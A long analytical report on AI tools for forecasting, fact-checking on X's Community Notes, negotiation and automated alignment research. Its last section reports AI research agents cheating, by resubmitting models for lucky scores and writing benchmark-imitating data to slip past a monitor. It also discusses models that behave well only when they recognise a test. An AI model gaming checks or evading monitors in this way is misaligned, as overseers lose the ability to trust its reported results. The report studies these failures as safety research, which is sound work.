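Forecasts of AI progress have an unusually poor record. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten cites this as one of many cases in which both people and AI had underestimated progress. Forecasting from past frequencies works in most fields but may fail where change keeps speeding up. Long-range forecasts are also harder to check because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. So a project can now build a tool that predicts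 next winter's cases about as well as skilled people do, but it can't yet show that the same tool would help with the dangers of advanced AI.

### How much specialised work adds

In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best specialised bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out. At that rate, the lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress, and Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding provides the equivalent of around nine. The true figure is probably lower, because Metaculus picked the five best bots after seeing the results, and some of them will have been lucky. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that general models trail specialised ones by about six months.

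Specialised work seems to have become more important as developers stopped using weaker models. One of Metaculus's own plain bots won the tournament in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026.

It is much less clear which parts of that work help. Among prize winners in autumn 2025, bots that calculated base rates explicitly did better (a correlation of 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1), as did bots that refused to give extreme probabilities (0.48). In the spring 2026 survey by Metaculus, both correlations had fallen to about zero. None of the 33 features in that survey had a statistically significant link to performance once Metaculus allowed for testing so many at once. The survey covered only about 40 bots, so it could easily have missed a real effect, but a project should still test the winners' methods on its own questions before copying them.

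Reliability may matter as much as clever design. One developer's bot lost 80 points on a single question because it confused the units. A top specialised bot gains 5 to 11 points a question over a plain one, so it needs between 7 and 16 questions to gain 80 points.

### What AlphaFold had to work with

Biology has a precedent for preparing a breakthrough with shared data and a fair test. AlphaFold, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Since 1971, biologists had been depositing protein shapes they had worked out by experiment in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. From 1994, a contest called CASP tested prediction methods every two years on proteins whose shapes experimenters knew but hadn't yet published, so nobody could fit a method to the answers. The results let everyone see which method worked best. In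 2020, the second version of AlphaFold, trained on about 170,000 shapes from the archive, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 at CASP, close to the accuracy of experiments.

Without the archive, DeepMind would have had little to train on, and without CASP it would have been harder to convince biologists that the method worked. But DeepMind also contributed a new architecture and a lot of compute. Thousands of laboratories took almost 50 years to fill the archive, so a small project could start a contest like CASP much more easily than it could fill such an archive. Forecasters have an advantage here because new answers arrive every day for free. But an election result from 2024 can't test a model trained on text that reports it, whereas a protein shape from 1971 was still good training data in 2020.

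### What the project needs

The tournament figures suggest that a small team can afford to build the technical core. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Contests have many entrants and involve some luck, so another developer with the same budget shouldn't expect to win.

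Running the tool is also cheap. The top 15 bots in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 per question. At that rate, updating forecasts on 200 questions every week would cost the ministry about $14,600 a year. A single forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. But contest bots are given their questions and have no users to support. The ministry would need an epidemiologist to check the questions, someone to connect and protect confidential data, and staff to work with officials. Their salaries would probably cost far more than the compute, and the tournament figures don't include them.

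| What the project needs | Published figure | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work for top-ten bots (Metaculus) | Their skills remain useful |
| Supply of new questions | About 2,047 a day from one automated system (*FutureWorld*) | Survives |
| Archive of dated documents | None | Survives |
| Settled questions for training | Just over 2,100 in one study (Afifi and colleagues) | Partly survives, but the new model may know the answers |
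| Scaffolding | About 28 model calls per question among prize winners (Metaculus) | Partly survives, after retesting |
| Further training | Running costs about 5 percent of a frontier model's (Afifi and colleagues) | The team must repeat it |
| Correction for consistent bias | Brier score better by 0.016 (Metaculus) | The team must refit it |
| Compute for each forecast | About $1.40 (Metaculus) | Changes with the new model's price |
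| Blind test | $50,000 in prizes for one tournament (Metaculus), or 50 days' wait for a full ForecastBench ranking (Forecasting Research Institute) | The test survives, but the tool's record starts again |
| Interface and permission to use data | None | Survives |

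## Getting a tool used, tested on negotiation and public debate

A health ministry may not use a forecasting tool even if it is accurate and cheap. Its epidemiologist may not trust the forecasts yet, and it may have no senior official willing to spend a year arguing for the tool. The purchasing office may have no category for it, and the data-protection officer may refuse to let patients' reports leave the building. A lawyer will ask who is responsible if the minister closes poultry markets because of a forecast that proves wrong. If all five have to agree, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the probability that the ministry adopts the tool is $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. A trial that completely convinces the epidemiologist raises this to only 41 percent.

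### Which obstacles a builder can remove

A project can do most about trust. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026, proposes testing an AI arbitrator alongside a real arbitration firm. The AI would receive the same evidence and reach its own decision, but only the firm's would be binding. After 100 disputes, the firm would have a record of the AI's decisions to examine without having relied on any of them. If the two disagreed in ten cases, someone would still have to work out which was right in each, since the firm can also be wrong.

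A project can get around some privacy rules by choosing a user who is already allowed to see the private data. For example, Forethought suggests a tool to check whether US agencies have good reasons for withholding documents from the public. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, can already legally read those documents. If the tool runs on the inspector's own secure computers, no document has to leave them.

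| Obstacle | What the project can do | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Users doubt the results | Publish a record and run trials alongside the existing process | Decide how much evidence is enough |
| The tool is awkward to use | Redesign it with a few real users | Give up some time for testing |
| Nobody inside argues for it | Find a team that already wants help | Back the tool when budgets are set |
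| Purchasing rules | Offer a free trial and prepare the paperwork | Approve a contract |
| Confidential data | Run the tool on the institution's own computers | Permit this use of the data |
| Uncertain legal standing | Draft clear terms and leave the decision to a person | Settle the law in court or by statute |

The law is the hardest of these to influence from outside. An AI arbitrator's rulings are of little use unless courts enforce them or the contract carries them out automatically. Forethought is unsure how serious this problem is, because courts might already uphold a contract that names an AI arbitrator. But companies may not risk much money on such a contract until a court has ruled on one, and a project can't hurry that ruling.

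Forethought expects businesses to adopt faster and cheaper ways to negotiate to save money. It expects governments and diplomats to adopt them more slowly, although the stakes may be highest in diplomacy. If the tools need a lot of compute, wealthy users could get most of the benefit. A builder who follows demand may therefore serve the people whose disputes matter least for preventing a catastrophe.

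### AI writers on Community Notes

Community Notes, the correction system on the social network X, removes several of these obstacles for outside developers. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In July 2025 X began letting developers connect AI programs that write notes. X has to approve the accounts, but developers don't need to persuade an editor to publish each note.

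Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe how X scores the notes. An algorithm uses past ratings to give each rater $u$ a position $f_u$, which closely matches the political left and right. In simplified form, it then explains the rating of note $n$ as

$$r_{un} \approx h_n + f_u s_n,$$

where $s_n$ measures how strongly the note appeals to one side and $h_n$ is its helpfulness score.

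In a simplified version of the formula, left-leaning raters are at −1 and right-leaning raters are at +1. If 90 people on the left rate a note helpful (1) and ten on the right rate it unhelpful (0), the note scores only 0.5, even though 90 percent of raters find it helpful. A note that 80 percent of each side find helpful scores 0.8. The full formula also allows for some raters being more generous than others and pulls notes with few ratings towards zero.

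AI writers quickly became a large part of this system. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell 2026), a study for the think tank R Street, counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, a period when their share of all new notes rose from 0.2 to 12.7 percent. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Among notes with enough ratings for a verdict, raters judged 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human notes helpful. By May, eight AI contributors were writing just over half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

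The gap in Purnell's figures probably overstates how good the AI notes are. During the period Li and Bakker studied, AI writers could work only on posts that enough users had flagged as misleading, while people could write about any post. Li and Bakker avoided this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. Their AI writer searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether the post needed a note, wrote one, and checked its links, length and tone. It skipped 29 percent of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7 percent because it had too little evidence.

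Over three months the system submitted 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes, the reverse of Purnell's ranking. The AI had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51. When people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated them equally in 71 percent of comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8 percent, and the human note higher in 13.2 percent. These results suggest that the AI notes were slightly better, but far from twice as good.

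Raters found the AI notes better sourced and less argumentative, but more often unnecessary, partly because the AI sometimes corrected jokes. Columbia Journalism Review also found that AI notes were not clearly better or worse than human ones, and reported that quality depends heavily on how each developer designs the bot.

Outsiders can write AI notes for X's Community Notes without negotiating a contract, and Indicator described the people behind the leading bots as hobbyists and researchers. But X's own AI writer produces 52 percent of the notes displayed on X, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system. X has published the writer's code, so outsiders can at least start from a working design.

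### When readers are the scarce resource

An AI can write a note in minutes, but the note still has to wait for volunteers to rate it. In Purnell's data, notes that got a verdict waited a median of 6.0 hours if an AI wrote them and 6.3 hours if a person did, a difference that could be due to chance. More than 70 percent of AI notes had no verdict. Most of those had too few ratings, and the algorithm held back others because only one side supported them. A 2026 study in *Nature Communications* found that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts but often arrive after the posts have spread most widely, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

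X could make better use of its volunteers. Purnell calculates that raters supplied 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human note it displayed. He estimates that showing raters notes from writers with good records first could nearly double the number of corrections reaching users. An outside developer can write better notes but can't decide which ones X shows its raters.

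Better writing also doesn't solve political disagreement. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (October 2026), Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, describes her bot's note correcting a false story about a politician's mental health. The note received five ratings. People and bots had proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about the story, and raters had approved about 2 percent of them when she checked.

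X limits how many notes a writer can submit if too few of them succeed. DiResta's bot therefore began writing about health too, including subjects such as the causes of body odour, and those notes did well. Writing them helps keep the bot active, but the limit also rewards developers for moving away from the disputes where corrections matter most. Her bot also had trouble finding evidence, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. The bot's developer can't remove those blocks, though an election office could remove the one on its own website.

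In October the news-rating company NewsGuard examined false claims about the US midterm elections and found that X had failed to flag 93.1 percent of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. X could display more notes by dropping the requirement that both sides agree, but the notes would then lose much of the trust that distinguishes them from ordinary fact-checks. A better AI note writer won't remove this requirement, because it is part of the system's design.

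Another company can't copy X's community along with its algorithm. Meta used X's open-source algorithm for its own version, which published only about 900 notes in its first six months in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. Meta also doesn't reduce the reach of a post that receives a note, so a published note may have less effect than the professional fact-checks that notes replaced.

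### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes selects statements that both sides already accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine tries to write such a statement for a small group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each person first writes an opinion privately. One model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines these predictions to choose which statements the group sees. The group picks one, its members criticise it, and the system revises it.

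In a hypothetical example, five people are discussing whether their town should close its centre to cars. Three want to close it, one runs a shop that depends on deliveries, and one can't walk far. A majority vote would close the centre outright. The system might instead propose closing it after ten in the morning, with exceptions for disabled drivers. If the shopkeeper then objected that some deliveries arrive at noon, the system could revise the hours.

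The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also moved closer together during the discussions. The researchers replicated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

A preference of 56 percent is modest, and the human mediators weren't professionals. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Participants didn't have to give anything up after agreeing, whereas two governments can accept the same paragraph about an arms limit and still refuse to dismantle any weapons. The experiment is therefore better evidence for AI as a facilitator than as a negotiator.

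Later work has applied similar methods to Community Notes. In *Supernotes* (2025), De, Bakker and colleagues had a language model combine several proposed notes into many new candidates. They then used a scoring model trained on past ratings to choose the candidate predicted to appeal to the widest range of users. In an experiment, people preferred the resulting notes to the best existing ones about three-quarters of the time.

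X has since adopted a version of the draft-and-revise cycle. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies notes that an AI drafts and volunteers rate. Raters can also suggest changes, and if they judge the note unhelpful, the AI revises and resubmits it. The cycle ends when the note has a stable helpful rating or after two weeks. This is a tougher test than a paid experiment because volunteers can ignore the note.

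Researchers have also started to test whether an AI can take a person's place in a discussion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes Habermolt, a project built by fellows of a programme in Cape Town, which explores whether AI agents can learn people's views and represent them faithfully when deliberating with each other. A participant in the Habermas Machine could reject a bad summary of her opinion, but a person whose agent misunderstands her and then makes concessions may notice the mistake only when she sees the final proposal.

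Forethought considers fast AI facilitation fairly feasible and would extend it to groups of up to 300. The AI would interview members separately, map their disagreements and circulate proposals until most could accept one. Members could try to cheat by lying or by hiding instructions to the AI in their answers. Letting everyone search the answers would expose some of this cheating but would also discourage people from sharing confidential information.

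### A fellowship for new tools

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) tried to get more tools of this kind started. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October. Fellows also got expert advice and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. They were to plan and build prototypes for reasoning and coordination, then present them to possible funders. FLF was willing to support some fellows for longer or help them start organisations.

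An organiser, replying to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, wrote that several of the 2025 projects have continued, in several cases with the foundation's support. The organiser was unsure whether there would be more fellowships. Continued work is a good sign, but it doesn't show adoption, because a team can improve a tool for years on grant money without attracting regular users. A better test would be how many people outside the team still use each tool six months after the fellowship, without pay or reminders.

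The fellowship's terms address builders' problems more directly than users' problems. Twelve weeks may be enough to build a prototype and try it in a friendly organisation, but a ministry could easily take longer to approve a purchase. A funder who also wanted adoption could pay an official to spend part of each week on a trial, so that somebody inside the institution had time to argue for the tool.

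### A delegate for each side

The negotiation tool that Vaintrob sketched earlier gives each party an AI delegate. Forethought's 2026 design adds a neutral mediator. Suppose ministry A wants vaccine doses from ministry B, and B wants early samples of new viruses from A. Each ministry gives its delegate background documents and answers questions about its priorities. The delegate then works out a strategy, and checks back only when it can't confidently predict its ministry's answer to an important question.

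The mediator talks to both delegates, or to the ministries. It can learn that A would accept two million doses and that B has four million to spare, without telling either side the other's position. It then looks for a deal that both would like. A might send samples within 48 hours and receive three million doses, the first million before winter. Each ministry sees the proposal with an explanation of why getting more would be hard.

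A trusted third party could run the mediator. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests open code and cryptographic protection, but says the necessary security doesn't exist today. It also considers making a delegate serve its user's real interests, instead of telling the user what sounds pleasant, an unsolved problem. A ministry wrongly told that its position is strong might lose a deal it needed. If both delegates and the mediator use the same underlying model, all three may also make the same mistake about the dispute, and probably nobody in the negotiation would catch it.

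Current systems are good enough for small experiments, such as deciding the temperature of a shared office. These experiments would show whether people find the tool convenient, but they would provide little evidence about its security, because a hostile intelligence service has no reason to attack a system that sets a thermostat.

### Why a perfect mediator still loses deals

Better technology won't remove a limitation that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. They studied a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. If their ranges of possible values overlap, either side can walk away and no outsider adds money, then no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This is because each side can gain by misrepresenting its value.

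Suppose ministry B may sell ministry A one batch of vaccine. The batch's value to each ministry is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 million. Both submit sealed offers. If A's offer is at least as high as B's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers.

If both offered their true values, they would make every worthwhile trade, but each has a reason not to. A buyer with a value of 0.9 who faces an honest seller gains an average of $202,500 by offering 0.9, but $270,000 by offering 0.6. The lower offer loses some trades but makes the rest much cheaper. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than their true value.

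In the standard equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, a buyer with value $v$ and a seller with value $c$ offer

$$b = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad s = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

over the range where trade is possible. They trade when $b \ge s$, which simplifies to

$$v - c \ge \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

If the batch is worth 0.8 to A and 0.5 to B, their offers are about 0.62 and 0.58, and they trade at 0.60. If it is worth only 0.6 to A, the offers are about 0.48 and 0.58, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have created $100,000 of value.

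To find the total loss, let $x$ be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. Small differences are more common than large ones, and the density of $x$ is $1-x$. The share of the possible gains that the two sides capture is therefore

$$\frac{\int_{1/4}^{1} x(1-x)\,dx}{\int_{0}^{1} x(1-x)\,dx} = \frac{9/64}{1/6} = \frac{27}{32} \approx 84\%.$$

The ministries miss about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent of the value, because the trades they miss are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this example. An outsider could pay both sides to be honest, but the payments would have to average at least one-sixth of a million dollars, as much as all the gains from trade.

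This result still applies if AI delegates are honest with the mediator, because a ministry can give its own delegate a false limit. Forethought accepts this and aims for a system in which lying rarely helps, or in which users can't easily tell when it would. A mediator could do better if it could check the claims, for instance by reading B's stock records. Ministries that negotiate every year also have a reputation to protect. Both remedies change the conditions the theorem assumes, and checking records requires even more trust in the mediator.

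The theorem also does not rule out what may be the tool's greatest benefit, finding deals that nobody had considered. Human negotiators who discuss only the price of vaccine may never learn that B would value virus samples more than money. In the example, perfect honesty would increase the gains by less than a fifth, but a second deal of the same kind would double them.

### Two willing users

A forecasting project can succeed by persuading one ministry, but a negotiation project has to persuade ministries on both sides, so this is another weakest-link problem. If each ministry independently has a 30 percent chance of agreeing to use the mediator, the chance that both agree is 9 percent.

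The two decisions probably aren't independent, though. When one government strongly recommends a mediator, the other may suspect the mediator of favouring that government. A project can reduce the suspicion by publishing the code, letting each side choose the model behind its own delegate, and asking a mutually trusted organisation to run the mediator. But it can't make a suspicious government accept the mediator.

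It is more promising to start with software that one side can use alone. Forethought suggests an app that helps people think through their position before they negotiate. Ministry A could use it to identify which concessions matter most to its departments, even if B had never heard of it. If B later adopted a similar tool, both would already know how to work with a delegate and could try the mediator on a minor issue, such as the format for sharing outbreak reports. A single project can build all of this without anyone's consent, and the app may be useful straight away, but the mediator can't speed up a deal until both ministries are willing to use it.

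## Automating safety research, and who controls the compute

A system that does safety research needs only one willing user, the organisation that runs it, whereas a negotiation tool needs willing users on both sides. In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for building such research systems by describing two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help developers build more capable AI systems, which then help more. In the other, AI systems help people make AI safer, which lets people safely use more capable systems for safety work. Carlsmith worries that the first loop will speed up while the second is still limited by a small number of human researchers. He therefore wants a great deal of AI labour directed at safety, above all at research on *alignment*, making AI systems behave as people intend.

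He thinks the best time to do this would be when AI systems can help greatly but can't yet overpower humanity. He isn't sure such a period will come, or that it would last long enough to be useful.

Some critics of this plan argue that nobody can rely on AI systems to work on alignment until those systems are aligned. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, replies that an AI system as good as the best human researchers should be much easier to make safe than a superintelligence, and could then help make a superintelligence safe. His reply works only if people can tell whether the system's research is good. Experiments in 2026 suggest that how well people can tell depends heavily on the kind of research.

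### One question through the system

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind, built at Anthropic. One of its tasks was to find out how to stop a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, from agreeing with users who are wrong, a failure researchers call *sycophancy*. For example, if a user writes that Sydney is surely the capital of Australia, the model should still answer Canberra.

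People first had to decide how to measure it. They chose several benchmarks from different sources and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each new training method closed. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark and the trained model scores $s$, the share closed is

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

A model that improves from 40 to 70 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The system combines the shares of the gap closed on $n$ benchmarks with a geometric mean, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$, and counts the total as zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve, so the agents can't do well by ignoring the hardest test. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40 percent. A method that closes 30 percent on all three scores 30 percent.

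Four agents then wrote a shared survey of earlier research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey, searched the web and each chose a method to try. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods had the small model generate its own non-sycophantic answers and then trained it on them. For example, a program could ask the model for Australia's capital without mentioning anyone's opinion, then train it to give the same answer to a user who insists it is Sydney.

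Before running an experiment, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system stored this paper unchanged so the agent couldn't invent a better rationale after seeing the result. A separate monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark questions or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor rejected code that didn't match its paper.

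Each approved method had about 30 minutes to train a model on one H200, a data-centre chip. Another program then scored the trained model on questions that the agents never saw. It also tested the model's mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, and disqualified any method that clearly made one of these worse. The agent posted its result to a forum where the others could read it and reuse the code, then started again. This continued until the scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

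The researchers tested the leading methods on a benchmark they had kept from the agents, and on Petri, an open-source tool that simulates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour. People didn't have to approve each experiment, but they could read the short papers to see what the agents had tried and why.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the forum, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the sycophancy gap instead of 23.3. Without the survey, they closed 20.7 percent instead of 29.4. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. They ran each condition once, so these figures are only suggestive. In another test, methods developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise, which is a good reason to work on the measurements before adding more agents.

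The search itself was cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. Training roughly 150 methods for half an hour each would take 75 hours on one chip, plus time for scoring. A small organisation could afford that, although it would also have to pay the people who choose and validate the benchmarks.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

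Chen and colleagues tried the system on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and making up facts. For each failure, the best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the Petri tests.

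For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed a total of 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The most striking example in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

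The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. That error is far too small to explain the deception result, but it could matter in a closer contest. On three of the seven failures, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

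Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test of what human guidance adds. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the survey of human research, and they mostly used known approaches. The experiment suggests that they didn't need a person to choose among published methods, though it is much weaker evidence about whether they could manage without the people who invented those methods.

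The researchers also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor. None of the 39 attempts was among the methods the researchers reported. The true number may be higher, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and judged suspected cheating, and could miss tricks that look reasonable to it. Using teams of agents may add a further risk, since a separate Anthropic study found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

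*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had already reported that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, another problem with a clear score. Together, these studies are good evidence that agents can speed up safety research once people have decided what to measure.

### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no predefined score. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model fees and extra money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

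One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. A hospital might need such a warning if a model trained on adult patients began to receive children's records.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Most experts the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the researchers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

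The agents started with sensible hypotheses, some of them close to the authors' own early ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days defending the conclusion that no good detector of the kind it sought existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because failing with a few signals doesn't show that no signal works.

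The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the authors did. Neither agent's own reviewer ever recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
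| Task | Reduce a known failure | Answer an open research question |
| Standard of success | Benchmarks that people chose beforehand | Experts' judgement of the finished paper |
| Feedback during the work | A score after each short experiment | AI reviews of whole drafts |
| Attempts | About 150 methods per failure | One paper per question |
| Outcome | Improvement on all ten failures | Two rejections |

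The same model powered both sets of agents, so underlying ability can't explain the difference in their results. Chen and colleagues had made most of the difficult judgements before their agents started. They had decided which behaviours mattered, which tests measured them and how much loss of general ability was acceptable. An agent that gave up on a promising method too early lost about half an hour, and another agent could pick the method up from the forum. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle the question, and one bad early decision could ruin the whole week's work.

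Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. When they repeated one question with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it showed many of the same weaknesses, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result is better evidence about what is hard for agents than about how long it will remain hard.

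### Errors that look like results

The papers in Kirgis's study were at least easy to recognise as bad. Flawed research that looks right to everyone who reads it is a more serious problem. Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The easiest kind can be checked by seeing whether a number has improved. In ordinary science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it, but they can correct mistakes with further experiments. Conceptual research has no such number or decisive experiment, so people mostly have to judge it by thinking it through, and they often disagree.

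Chen's ten failures are of the easiest kind, and Kirgis's questions are mostly ordinary science. Safety research also has to answer conceptual questions, such as whether good behaviour in today's tests is evidence about a future model that may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how automating safety research could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. In their imagined research programme, each generation of AI agents helps judge whether the next is safe. They can't test this by releasing a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so the agents gather indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the new model. If that judgement is wrong, people may confidently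 release a dangerous system.

Training agents to satisfy human reviewers can make their mistakes harder to catch. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 16 of those. If the agent is trained on the reviewers' verdicts, it learns to avoid the kinds of error they caught, but it is also rewarded for the four wrong papers they missed. Its later papers may contain fewer errors, but reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

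AI agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can read the name, it can tell that it is being tested for hidden aims, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it has none.

Combining many results is difficult too. Suppose a safety decision rests on five tests, each with a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If half of each test's misses come from one mistaken assumption that all five share, the chance is about 1 in 10. Even if every paper reports its own uncertainty correctly, the combined estimate can be wrong by a factor of about 300. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions.

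Human researchers make all of these mistakes to some degree. In most sciences, later experiments correct them, as when physicists abandoned the ether, the substance they had thought carried light waves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't always rely on later correction, because the first sign of an error could be a dangerous system already in use.

Carlsmith takes the problem seriously but is more hopeful. When people can't check a piece of research directly, he suggests checking the process that produced it. Researchers could train an AI system on easy problems, test whether its good work carries over to harder ones they can still check, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't. He also suggests automating experimental research first, then using the AI labour to develop better ways of checking the rest.

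The disagreement is partly about whether people can separate the two kinds of work cleanly. According to Bowkis and colleagues, even an apparently routine experiment involves many small decisions about what to test and how to present it, and mistakes in those decisions affect the larger judgements. A project can follow Carlsmith's order and still heed their warning by keeping people in charge of deciding what the results mean. This would slow the project somewhat, and if models improve quickly, the people could become the bottleneck.

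### Why capabilities research may gain more

Speeding up safety research isn't enough if the same agents speed up dangerous work even more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A model that writes better code passes more tests, but a model that has become more honest can get the same score on a safety test as one that has become better at hiding its misbehaviour.

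A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If agents can take over a share $m$ of the work and do it $k$ times faster, while the rest continues at its old pace, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-m) + m/k}.$$

Suppose agents work ten times faster than people and can do 80 percent of capabilities research but only 50 percent of safety research. Capabilities research then runs about 3.6 times as fast as before, and safety research about 1.8 times. Safety researchers would get much more done each year, but they would finish only about half as much work as before in the time it takes to reach each new level of capability. Faster agents wouldn't solve this, because safety research could never go more than twice as fast while people still do half of it.

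A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a stronger version of this argument. Capabilities research ultimately has objective measures such as revenue, whereas people have to rely on fallible judgement to tell whether an AI system is aligned. The commenter thinks capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

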